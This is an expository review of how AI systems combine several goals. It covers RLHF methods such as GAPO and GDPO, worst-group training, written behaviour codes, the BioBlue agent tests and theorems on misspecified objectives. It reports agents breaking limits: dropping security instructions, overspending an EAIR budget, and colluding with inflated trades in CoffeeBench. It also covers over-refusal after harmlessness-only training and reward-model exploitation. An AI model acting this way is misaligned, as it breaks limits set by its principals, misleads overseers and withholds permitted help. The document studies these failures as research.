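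Experiments that interfere with the brain have less clear results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area often linked to value, left economic choices unchanged. But Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, concluded that the area does help compare the values of options. Even when activity in a brain area tracks value, the brain may not use that activity to choose.

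Vamplew and colleagues accept that the prefrontal cortex may contain something like a common currency, but object that its exchange rates shift, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This counts against fixed weights on food and water, but not against a single utility. An agent whose single utility penalises squared deviations from its set points also values food more when it is hungry.

Sripada's most useful distinction for designers is between the currency an agent uses to learn and the one it uses to choose. Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action. A program that learns rock, paper, scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time, and these probabilities do not measure what any move is worth. Critics count this as choice without value. Sripada replies that a single total of rewards drove every adjustment.

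An artificial agent could likewise learn from one combined total and have no explicit values when it acts, or it could keep a separate value for each goal and add them just before it acts. Designers cannot infer from brains which arrangement is better, because evolution selected brains for reproduction and not for being easy to correct. Brains do show that a capable agent can run on many separate signals. Engineers who want to see how an agent trades its goals against one another have to build in separate estimates that the agent uses when it chooses.

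## Training language models on several goals

The language models behind AI assistants learn all their goals in a single neural network, without a separate module for each. The network has to learn to be helpful, by doing well what the user asks, and harmless, for example by refusing to assist with a crime. Developers may score the two goals separately during training, but training on either goal changes the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so developers have to combine the goals at some stage.

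### Where training merges the goals

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and from example conversations.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It can then score any answer.
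4. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, set it out, the model in the last step maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the size of the penalty. Staying close to the starting model is therefore already a second goal, merged with the first by a fixed weight.

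The goals can merge as early as step 2. If people only choose the better answer, each of them weighs helpfulness against harm, and nobody records how. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset avoids this by recording separately, for each of its 83,400 entries, which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless.

Developers who have separate ratings can still merge them by training one reward model on both. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that such mixed models frequently did worse than models trained on only one of the goals.

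The usual way to keep the goals separate for longer is to train a reward model for each goal and add their scores with fixed weights. This raises the problem of units again, because the scores of different reward models have no common scale.

The last two places to combine the goals come later still. An algorithm can calculate separately how each reward would change the network and then combine the changes. Or developers can train a separate model for each goal and average the models' parameters, a method known as rewarded soups.

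### Combining the changes to the network

A gradient points in the direction of parameter change that raises a score fastest, and its length measures how fast the score rises. With fixed weights, adding the goals' gradients has the same effect as adding their rewards. Combining gradients instead of rewards makes a difference only if the weights depend on the gradients, as they do in gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), which Li and colleagues propose.

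GAPO builds on an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). If g₁ to gₘ are the gradients for m goals, MGDA chooses weights α₁ to αₘ, none negative and adding up to 1, that

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ‖²

The algorithm moves the parameters along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every goal. The algorithm stops when the average is zero, because no small step can then improve all of them.

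GAPO first divides each gradient by its own length raised to a power p, which is 1 or 2, and then solves the same problem. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0) and the gradient for harmlessness is (−1, 1). The rules then have these effects, for a small step and up to a common factor:

| Rule | Direction of the step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
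|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards added with equal weights | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | −1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.59 | +0.21 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.08, 0.12) | +0.31 | +0.04 |

Adding the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness sacrifices harmlessness because the gradient for helpfulness is larger. MGDA improves both goals by the same amount. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness because a goal that has almost reached its best level then limits how much the other can improve. GAPO gives more of the improvement to the goal with the larger gradient, on the assumption that this goal has more room to improve.

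Li and colleagues prove that GAPO's step improves every goal unless the model has reached a point where no small step could improve them all. Such a point need not be on the Pareto front, because a large change might still improve every goal. Unlike the proof, the experiments used only the gradients of the network's last layer, because storing a full gradient for each goal takes too much memory. A step that is good for both goals in that layer may not be good for both in the whole network.

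They trained Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared GAPO with five other methods. Two of these pursued a single goal. Of the others, Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while requiring a minimum level of harmlessness, and Fast RL adds the two rewards using weights that it adjusts during training. The results on 8,210 test prompts were as follows.

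| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both versions of GAPO do at least as well as Safe RLHF, Fast RL and MGDA on both scores and better on at least one, so their advantage does not depend on how one weighs the scores. The model trained only on harmlessness refused most requests.

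The researchers used the same reward models to train the models and to score them, so some of the gains may come from answers that exploit the reward models' errors. They also had another language model, GPT-4o, judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with p = 1 again did better than Safe RLHF, but the version with p = 2 did much worse than it had on the reward models' scores. They tested only one starting model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Its method also looks for steps that improve every goal, but learns from people's preferences without a reward model.

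In Safe RLHF, the starting model's average harmlessness was already above the floor of 0, so the multiplier on harmlessness quickly fell and the training concentrated on helpfulness. The algorithm still met its constraint, because the floor applied only to the average, which stayed above 0 even though almost a third of the answers were harmful. Li and colleagues, however, treat the shift towards helpfulness as a failure of the method.

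Li and colleagues also tested a version called P-GAPO, which lets users choose a trade-off. It rescales every gradient to length 1 and adds the gradients with fixed weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, in either order, it mostly did better than adding the rewards, but with 0.2 and 0.8, adding the rewards did slightly better. Rewarded soups, which keeps the goals separate the longest, did worse than both methods throughout this test.

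P-GAPO has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Two gradients of length 1 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 cannot cancel out, so the algorithm does not settle at a compromise. It keeps moving towards the favoured goal until it cannot improve that goal any further, so the trade-off users get depends partly on when the developers stop training.

### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's total reward with the group:

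advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that calculating advantages from a total of several rewards erases distinctions. If one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns one of two possible points, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the second answer earns both points.

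An alternative, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately, adds the results with any weights the designer chooses, and rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. In the example, an answer that earns both points now has an advantage of 1.41. The change also matters when answers earn the same total, as can happen when a model writes four answers and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format.

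| Answer | Correct | Right format | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the correct answer because correctness is rarer in this group. This preference comes from variance normalisation, so the relative weight of the goals changes from one question to the next, depending on the other answers the model wrote.

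GDPO does not restore every distinction between answers. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first point and a third earns only the second. Because each answer earns exactly one point, its two normalised scores are equal and opposite under GDPO's formula. They cancel when added, so the model learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would tell these answers apart, which contradicts their own formula.

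In the first experiment, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples of using software tools, with one reward for correct use and one for format. They averaged the results over five runs. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler fix, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted answers.

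The second experiment is more informative about conflicting goals. The researchers trained the models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. In the run that the researchers show in most detail, the model was earning nearly all of the reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell.

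Reducing the weight on length had little effect at first. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. What worked better was to award the length point only if the answer was also correct. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on problems from AIME, an American competition, were:

| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
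| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Awarding the point for brevity only when the answer is correct gives a model less reason to sacrifice correctness for brevity. Suppose a long answer is certain to be correct and a short one is correct with probability p. If the two points are independent, the long answer scores 1 and the short one scores 1 + p on average, so the short answer does better unless it is certain to be wrong. With the condition, the short answer scores 2p on average, so it does better only if p is above 0.5.

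The condition makes the model lose more reward for errors, but the model still maximises a single number, and correctness doesn't get strict priority. Liu and colleagues write that the condition forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. However, if the model can choose between a long answer that is certain to be correct and a short one with a 60% chance of being correct, the short one has the higher expected reward.

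None of these experiments included a reward for harmlessness. Simple rules can check length, format and most mathematical answers, but not whether advice is dangerous.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Goals can also conflict because people disagree. Suppose 80% of users rate one style of answer at 9 and another at 6, while the other 20% rate them at 3 and 5. The first style has the higher average, 7.8 compared with 5.8. The worst-group approach applies the worst-score rule to groups of people, so it would choose the second style, whose lowest group rating is 5 rather than 3.

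*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes training for the worst-off group as a game between two players. One player adjusts the language model to reduce a weighted sum of the groups' losses, where a loss measures how badly the model fits a group's preferences. The other sets the weights to maximise that sum, which puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss. The paper also shows that the best possible policy has the same form as in ordinary training. If the prompt identifies the group and the model can learn an ideal answer for each group, training does not have to trade one group's preferences against another's. The worst-group rule matters when the model cannot serve all the groups perfectly.

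The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1956 that in games of this kind, a player who receives a list of payoffs in each round can, under certain conditions, bring the average payoffs as close as desired to a target set. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) explains why this guarantee does not carry over to language models. The theorem requires a convex target set and an exact best response in every round. Training adjusts a neural network whose policy is not a convex function of its parameters, and it uses learned, approximate values. It may therefore get stuck at a poor response without anyone knowing.

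The requirement that the target be convex is probably the smaller difficulty for this rule, because a target such as "every group scores at least 5" is convex. The theorem also concerns only the average over all rounds. Training may swing between a model that suits one group and a model that suits another, and the average can look good even though neither model suits both groups. Developers release one network, and they cannot get the average behaviour of many networks by averaging their parameters. Paxton lists guarantees for neural networks as an open problem and notes that developers do not set up mainstream training as a game of this kind.

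### The case against a single reward

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that training and testing on average preferences leave out the cases where it is hardest to know what a model should do. They distinguish conflicts between goals, disagreements between people with a legitimate stake in the decision, and requests that lack essential information. In one of their examples, a cybersecurity expert asks for code that analyses vulnerabilities. A model trained on a single reward may refuse, or comply without asking whether the expert has permission.

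Critics of a single reward have three main objections. A weighted sum lets a high score on one goal hide a serious violation of another. Maximising that sum also cannot reach options where the Pareto front curves inward. Finally, a reward that represents average opinion may suit no actual group of people. These critics recommend keeping a list of separate rewards and adding strict priorities or minimum levels where no trade-off is acceptable. They do not reject training on human feedback, and they want to reserve the more elaborate procedures for difficult cases.

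The experiments on language models support the first criticism of fixed weights. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics test, the easy reward for length made up for wrong answers. But their remedy was a better formula for the single reward. Bao and colleagues recommend the kind of floor that Li and colleagues tested, but that floor left almost a third of answers harmful.

The argument about dents is weaker for language models, because they choose their words partly at random. Like the office robot tossing a coin, a model that refused half of the expert's requests and fully answered the other half might achieve acceptable averages, although every answer would be bad.

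Some of the conflict may also come from the prompts. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces it to prompts that limit which combinations of rewards any answer can achieve. The paper's method rewrites these prompts so that answers can earn several rewards. It raised the overall reward by an average of 4.6% in training on all the goals together. This fits Bao and colleagues' view that conflicts are concentrated in particular cases, but the method again doesn't change how the rewards are combined.

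Bao and colleagues also tested four current models on 91 difficult prompts they had constructed, which involved conflict, disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers dealt with these problems properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. The results demonstrate what ordinary tests overlook, as the researchers claim. They do not show that single rewards caused the failures, because the test included no comparable model trained on separate rewards. A single reward could also give points for asking a necessary question.

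They reply to the objection that the necessary tools already exist by arguing that each tool fails when used alone. In their example, someone at a hospital asks for an urgent briefing on a suspected data leak. A model can't tell from a list of rewards for speed, usefulness and privacy whether that person is authorised to see the data. This is a good argument for asking first, but it applies equally to models with one reward or ten.

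### Priorities written in words

Developers also rank goals in documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Microsoft opened a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Bao and colleagues list Constitutional AI and instruction hierarchies among the ways to build priorities into a model. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training with a written set of principles, and instruction hierarchies train a model to put privileged instructions first.

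Microsoft's draft code of conduct is meant to keep people in control of the company's future models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Under the wording of these rules, a good result cannot excuse a violation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document should guide model development from 2027.

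To train a model on such a rule, developers have to turn it into feedback. The most direct way is to give credit for a completed task only if the model broke no rule, similar to Liu and colleagues' conditional point. Suppose a cautious approach never breaks a rule and completes 60% of tasks, while a bolder approach breaks a rule on 5% of tasks and completes 90% of the rest. The cautious approach earns 0.6 on average and the bolder one earns 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A model trained to maximise this reward would learn the bolder approach, even though the code forbids every violation.

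A large extra penalty would reverse this result, but developers would have to choose its size, because a rule that says "never" does not specify one. Training can therefore turn a strict written rule into one that gains on other goals can outweigh, without anyone deciding that it should.

### From separate rewards to separate goals

A goal can also have its own reward and still have almost no effect on the model. In one experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the helpfulness score was a word count that reached its maximum at 120 words, and the harmlessness score came from a classifier that detects toxic language. The harmlessness score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training, because a polite answer can assist with something dangerous without containing any toxic language. The model could therefore learn very little about harmlessness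 from these rewards.

Even rewards that measure the right things do not ensure that the network stores the goals separately. GAPO keeps two gradients and GDPO keeps two normalised scores, but both make a single update to shared parameters at each step. After training, neither method identifies which parameters serve which goal.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for a division between goals inside reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They identified neurons, the network's basic units, that were associated with helpfulness or harmlessness, and found that these neurons promoted the corresponding behaviour. The two goals were therefore partly distinguishable inside the network. But the neurons for one goal often suppressed the other, so strengthening the harmlessness neurons could make the reward model worse at recognising a helpful answer. A language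 model trained on a reward model's scores may divide the goals differently, or not at all.

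## Whether language-model agents keep several goals in balance

Developers can keep a language model's goals separate when they deploy it, however they trained it. They describe each goal in the prompt, report a separate score for each after every action, and let the model decide how to combine them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models set up this way keep their goals in balance over a long series of decisions. They used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps.

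### Four tasks in plain text

At each step, the model receives a few numbers, outputs one or two whole numbers and then receives its reward. The tasks have no maps or pictures.

- **One set point.** The model keeps a level in a simulated body near its target by choosing how much to eat. Random changes also push the level up or down.
- **Two set points.** The model does the same for two levels, each with a target of 100. The levels do not affect each other, and the supply of food is unlimited.
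- **Two harvests.** The model divides up to ten units per step between two harvests, and more of either is always better.
- **A renewable supply.** The model harvests potatoes, which regrow faster the more of them it leaves. It should also keep the size of its harvest steady.

In the tasks with set points, the model loses reward when a level leaves a narrow band around its target. The reward for each of the two harvests grows more slowly as the harvest gets larger. When a task has two goals, the model is shown a separate reward for each but no total.

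None of this requires planning. For the two levels, the model only needs to eat the shortfall when a level is below 100 and eat nothing when it is above. For the two harvests, it can give the next units to the smaller one.

### Good starts and runaway goals

Both models mostly kept the single level near its target. With two levels, they often did well for tens of steps and then raised one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini managed both levels for about 40 steps, then began to consume too much for the second, which finished 227 above its target. In the most extreme run, it repeatedly raised the amount it consumed by five units, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. That level ended 10,978 above its target of 100, while the other stayed close to its target.

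GPT-4o-mini was able to correct such an excess. At step 62 of another run, the second level was 48 above its target, and the model ate almost nothing for that level until the excess had fallen to 31. It then began eating five units a step and finished 131 above the target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the models usually did not recover once runaway behaviour had started.

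In the harvest task, the two harvest totals started at 110 and 120. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first harvest. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If the score for each harvest were the square root of its total, for example, another unit of the second harvest would then have added 2.6 times as much to the score as another unit of the first.

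The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt explaining that balancing the harvests is beneficial. This helped noticeably but did not solve the problem. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o-mini chose (5, 5), (4, 6), (3, 7), (2, 8), (1, 9) and (0, 10), then repeated the last choice for the remaining 94 steps. It ended with 125 and 1,105.

The failures with the renewable supply were milder. GPT-4o-mini let the potatoes reach their maximum of 20 but then began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 in rotation, fewer than it could have taken. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, which slowed the regrowth.

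These runs show that the failures happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading the logs, and they print selected excerpts from the runs without overall scores. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different steps and either goal can take over. That is a fair objection to averages, but counting the failed runs would have avoided this problem.

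### Why one goal takes over

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's first explanation is that the models imitate their own earlier actions. A language model continues the text it is given, and after 50 steps most of that text is a record of its own actions. The run that went from (5, 5) to (0, 10) in even steps and the run that kept adding five both look like continuations of a number sequence.

A second explanation is that the models fall back on a habit of maximising, perhaps acquired in reinforcement learning, where more reward is always better. This would explain why the levels kept rising. But food was unlimited, so a model that was maximising the level could have eaten a million units at once. The models instead added five at a time, which fits imitation better.

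The third explanation is that the imbalance comes from training that adds up separate rewards. An agent that values only the sum of two harvests loses nothing by neglecting one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training with diminishing returns would make balance the best strategy. However, the rewards in these tasks already had diminishing returns or set points, so an agent that added them up would still have kept both goals in balance. This explanation therefore holds only if a habit from training overrode the rewards that the models saw in the tasks.

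The researchers also consider whether long, repetitive tasks shift a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, which they cautiously compare to boredom or fatigue.

Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. The most direct is to remove the history and show the model only the current levels, which contain all the information it needs. If the failures disappear, imitation is the likely cause, but if they persist, the result is harder to interpret, because a level of 5,000 still reflects past behaviour and might prompt the model to continue it. Other experiments would insert a few excessive actions into the record of a run without failures to see whether the model continues them, delete single steps to find which ones trigger a failure, and call the feedback a penalty instead of a reward.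 Pihlakas also proposes fine-tuning models on balanced runs, though success would not by itself show that summed rewards had caused the imbalance.

Other research supports the idea that agents copy themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) finds that agents in identical situations imitate their earlier replies more strongly when they can see a longer history. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models stick to their previous reasoning just as firmly when it was wrong as when it was right. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents kept repeating actions even when they had summaries designed to preserve what they had already done. Its remedy is to train each agent on the moments when it broke out of a loop by itself.

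Self-imitation does not fully explain the runaway behaviour. The models could have copied their own earlier actions just as easily with one set point, yet they mostly managed that task. A later version of *BioBlue* favours imitation as the cause but leaves open why the behaviour appears only with several goals.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of BioBlue on models from 2026, and GPT-4o-mini's behaviour is a poor predictor of how newer models behave. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to manage a simulated fund for maximum profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted away from its instructions, but newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly drifted over 30 steps.

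The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. These results fit the imitation explanation, but they concern holding on to one of two incompatible goals, which is a different problem from having to serve both.

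Which goal an agent follows can also depend on values that its model acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. In one experiment, the instructions required the agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instructions required security and the comments were in favour of speed, it showed no such drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction in this experiment, but in another, comments about the usefulness of data led Grok to stop protecting users' privacy.

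Performance targets can likewise lead agents to break ethical and legal limits. Miles Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios for *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Depending on the model, agents broke the limits in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most models did so at least a quarter of the time. Some later judged their own conduct unethical, so they could recognise the limits they had broken. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) adds that longer tasks and unreliable tools make agents less likely to satisfy their constraints, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

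The most recent of these tests, *EAIR* (October 2026), examines groups of agents in simulated companies. In one scenario, the agents had a customer-service target and a budget of $40 per quarter for payments to customers. An agent could approve up to $20 without asking anyone. The researchers ran each of ten models three times under mild pressure to meet the target and three times under strong pressure.

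| Pressure | Runs in which permitted payments together broke the budget | Average total paid | Success on the service target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 21 of 30 | $62.83 | 7.3% |
| Strong | 26 of 30 | $71.96 | 7.3% |

Including one run that went over in another way, the agents exceeded the budget in 48 of 60 runs. Three payments of $20 are each within an agent's authority but come to $60. The agents had access to the shared limit and often failed to apply it to the next payment. The extra spending under strong pressure did nothing for the service target. (The two conditions differed in the wording of the prompt, the consequences on the agents' dashboard and the warnings from managers, so the experiment does not reveal which of these mattered.)

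Current models can keep going for longer than BioBlue's 100 steps. In *FM-Bench* (2026), 15 models each ran a football club for 20 simulated years, with 340 to 400 decision points, and all of them finished. *CEO-Bench* (2026) is harder. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended a 500-day simulation of a start-up with more than the $1 million they began with, and a simple rule-based program beat every model. Both benchmarks test endurance and planning more than balance, because the models manage prices, staff and budgets as means to one final result, much as AlphaZero balances attack and defence to win.

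When a business simulation rewards only one result, models may sacrifice things the score doesn't measure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), some pairs of models with a revenue target agreed to sell the same goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could count the sales as revenue. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between vending businesses in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

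### When the model supplies the combination rule

In BioBlue, the prompt and feedback presented the goals separately, but nobody had specified how to combine them. The model had to choose how to combine them at every step, and by step 50 its choices often no longer followed the rule they had followed at step 5. Giving an agent separate goals therefore does not ensure that it pursues them all.

This is not evidence for the single-utility design either, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not run the same tasks with one combined reward. Pihlakas notes that the models ignored the negative rewards they received as they overshot. The models might have ignored a negative total as well.

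Ordinary software can stop an agent from pursuing one goal too far. In the EAIR scenario, a payment system that kept a running total and refused any payment that would take it above $40 would have prevented all 48 breaches. It would not have improved the agents' poor record on the service target, because a limit on one goal cannot make an agent attend to another. To do that, the software would have to choose the action itself, which is easy when the task is to keep two numbers near 100 but much harder when the goal is good customer service.

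## Whether separate goals limit the damage from a wrong one

The main safety argument for keeping goals separate is that the other goals can counteract a mistaken one. If the office robot's delivery score is wrong, its care score might still stop it from scraping the furniture. Whether this works depends on the combination rule and on whether the mistake is a score that is too high, a score that is too low, or a goal the designers left out.

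### Four rules and three faults

Suppose the robot has three plans, and every score is correct to begin with.

| Plan | Deliveries | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Steady round | 8 | 8 |
| Rush | 10 | 1 |
| Short round | 5 | 6 |

The four main rules all select the steady round. With a weight of 1 on each goal, it totals 16 and the other plans total 11. It has the highest care score, so a strict priority order that puts care first also selects it. It delivers the most among the plans that meet a floor of 3 on care, and its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of any other plan.

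The next table shows what the robot does after one thing goes wrong. In the last row, it has a fourth plan, to prop the fire doors open. This plan scores (9, 9), but none of the robot's scores measures fire safety.

| Fault | Weighted sum | Care first | Floor of 3 on care | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries for the rush read 30, not 10 | Rush | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Care for the rush reads 9, not 1 | Rush | Rush | Rush | Rush |
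| Deliveries for the steady round read 4, not 8 | Steady | Steady | Short | Short |
| Care for the steady round reads 4, not 8 | Steady | Short | Steady | Short |
| Fire safety has no score | Open doors | Open doors | Open doors | Open doors |

In the first row, the scanner may be counting each parcel three times when the robot drives fast. The 20 extra points decide the choice under the weighted sum but have no effect under the worst-score rule, because the rush still has a care score of 1 however high the delivery reading is.

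In the second row, the bump sensor misses scrapes at high speed. This error hides the rush's only low score, so all four rules fail. The delivery score is accurate, but it contains no information about the furniture.

The worst-score rule is the only one that fails no matter which goal's score reads too low. The harm here is modest, since the short round loses 3 points of deliveries and 2 of care, while the rush loses 7 points of care. A broken sensor can do more harm. If the care sensor gives a meaningless reading between 0 and 1 for every plan, those readings alone determine the choice under the worst-score rule and under care first. No plan meets the floor, and the weighted sum selects the rush.

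An error of e points on one of n equally weighted scores moves their average by e/n in either direction. The same error can lower the worst score by the full e, but cannot raise it beyond the next-lowest score. This is a reason to use the worst-score rule when scores are likely to be inflated, and to average when sensors are likely to read too low. Inflated scores are probably the greater danger for an agent that searches through many plans, because the search tends to find the plans whose scores are too high.

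None of the rules rules out the plan with open fire doors while fire safety is missing from the agent's goals. If the designers add fire safety as a goal, and the plan with open doors scores 0 on it while the other plans score 10, the weighted sum and the worst-score rule both choose the steady round again. The priority order does so only if fire safety ranks above care, and the floor design only if fire safety has its own floor.

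### Goals that nobody scored

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a general version of the fire-door problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an unscored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a scored one, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

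Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The company scores only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts with high diversity and wellbeing, it might go through these stages:

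| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Scored total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system improves things for people at first and then leaves them worse off than before, while its own score rises throughout.

The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below 0. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for people. Second, at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute is worth less to people, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before.

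These theorems assume that the robot's objective always rises when a scored attribute rises. This holds for a weighted sum and for a sum of square roots, so diminishing returns give no protection. The one-step argument also applies to the other rules. A robot could use the freed resources to raise all its scores a little under the worst-score rule, to raise the top goal under a priority order, or to raise the goal it maximises under a rule with a floor. The argument no longer applies once the scores stop rising. If the recommender had targets of 5 for revenue and for engagement, then once it reached both it would gain nothing by taking more from diversity and wellbeing, though it would have no reason to protect diversity or wellbeing either.

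Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that holds every unscored attribute constant, so any gain in its score is a real gain for people. But the robot would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

Designers could try to make the list complete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much they would have to specify. To keep a highly capable agent safe, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D is the gap between an acceptable result and the result of maximising an arbitrary objective, and p is the best chance that such an agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The result applies to any objective that gives each outcome a number, however many separate scores go into that number.

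If an acceptable result is worth 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph takes up. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that designers would need to describe millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were out of reach. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but people's preferences probably have more structure than either version allows.

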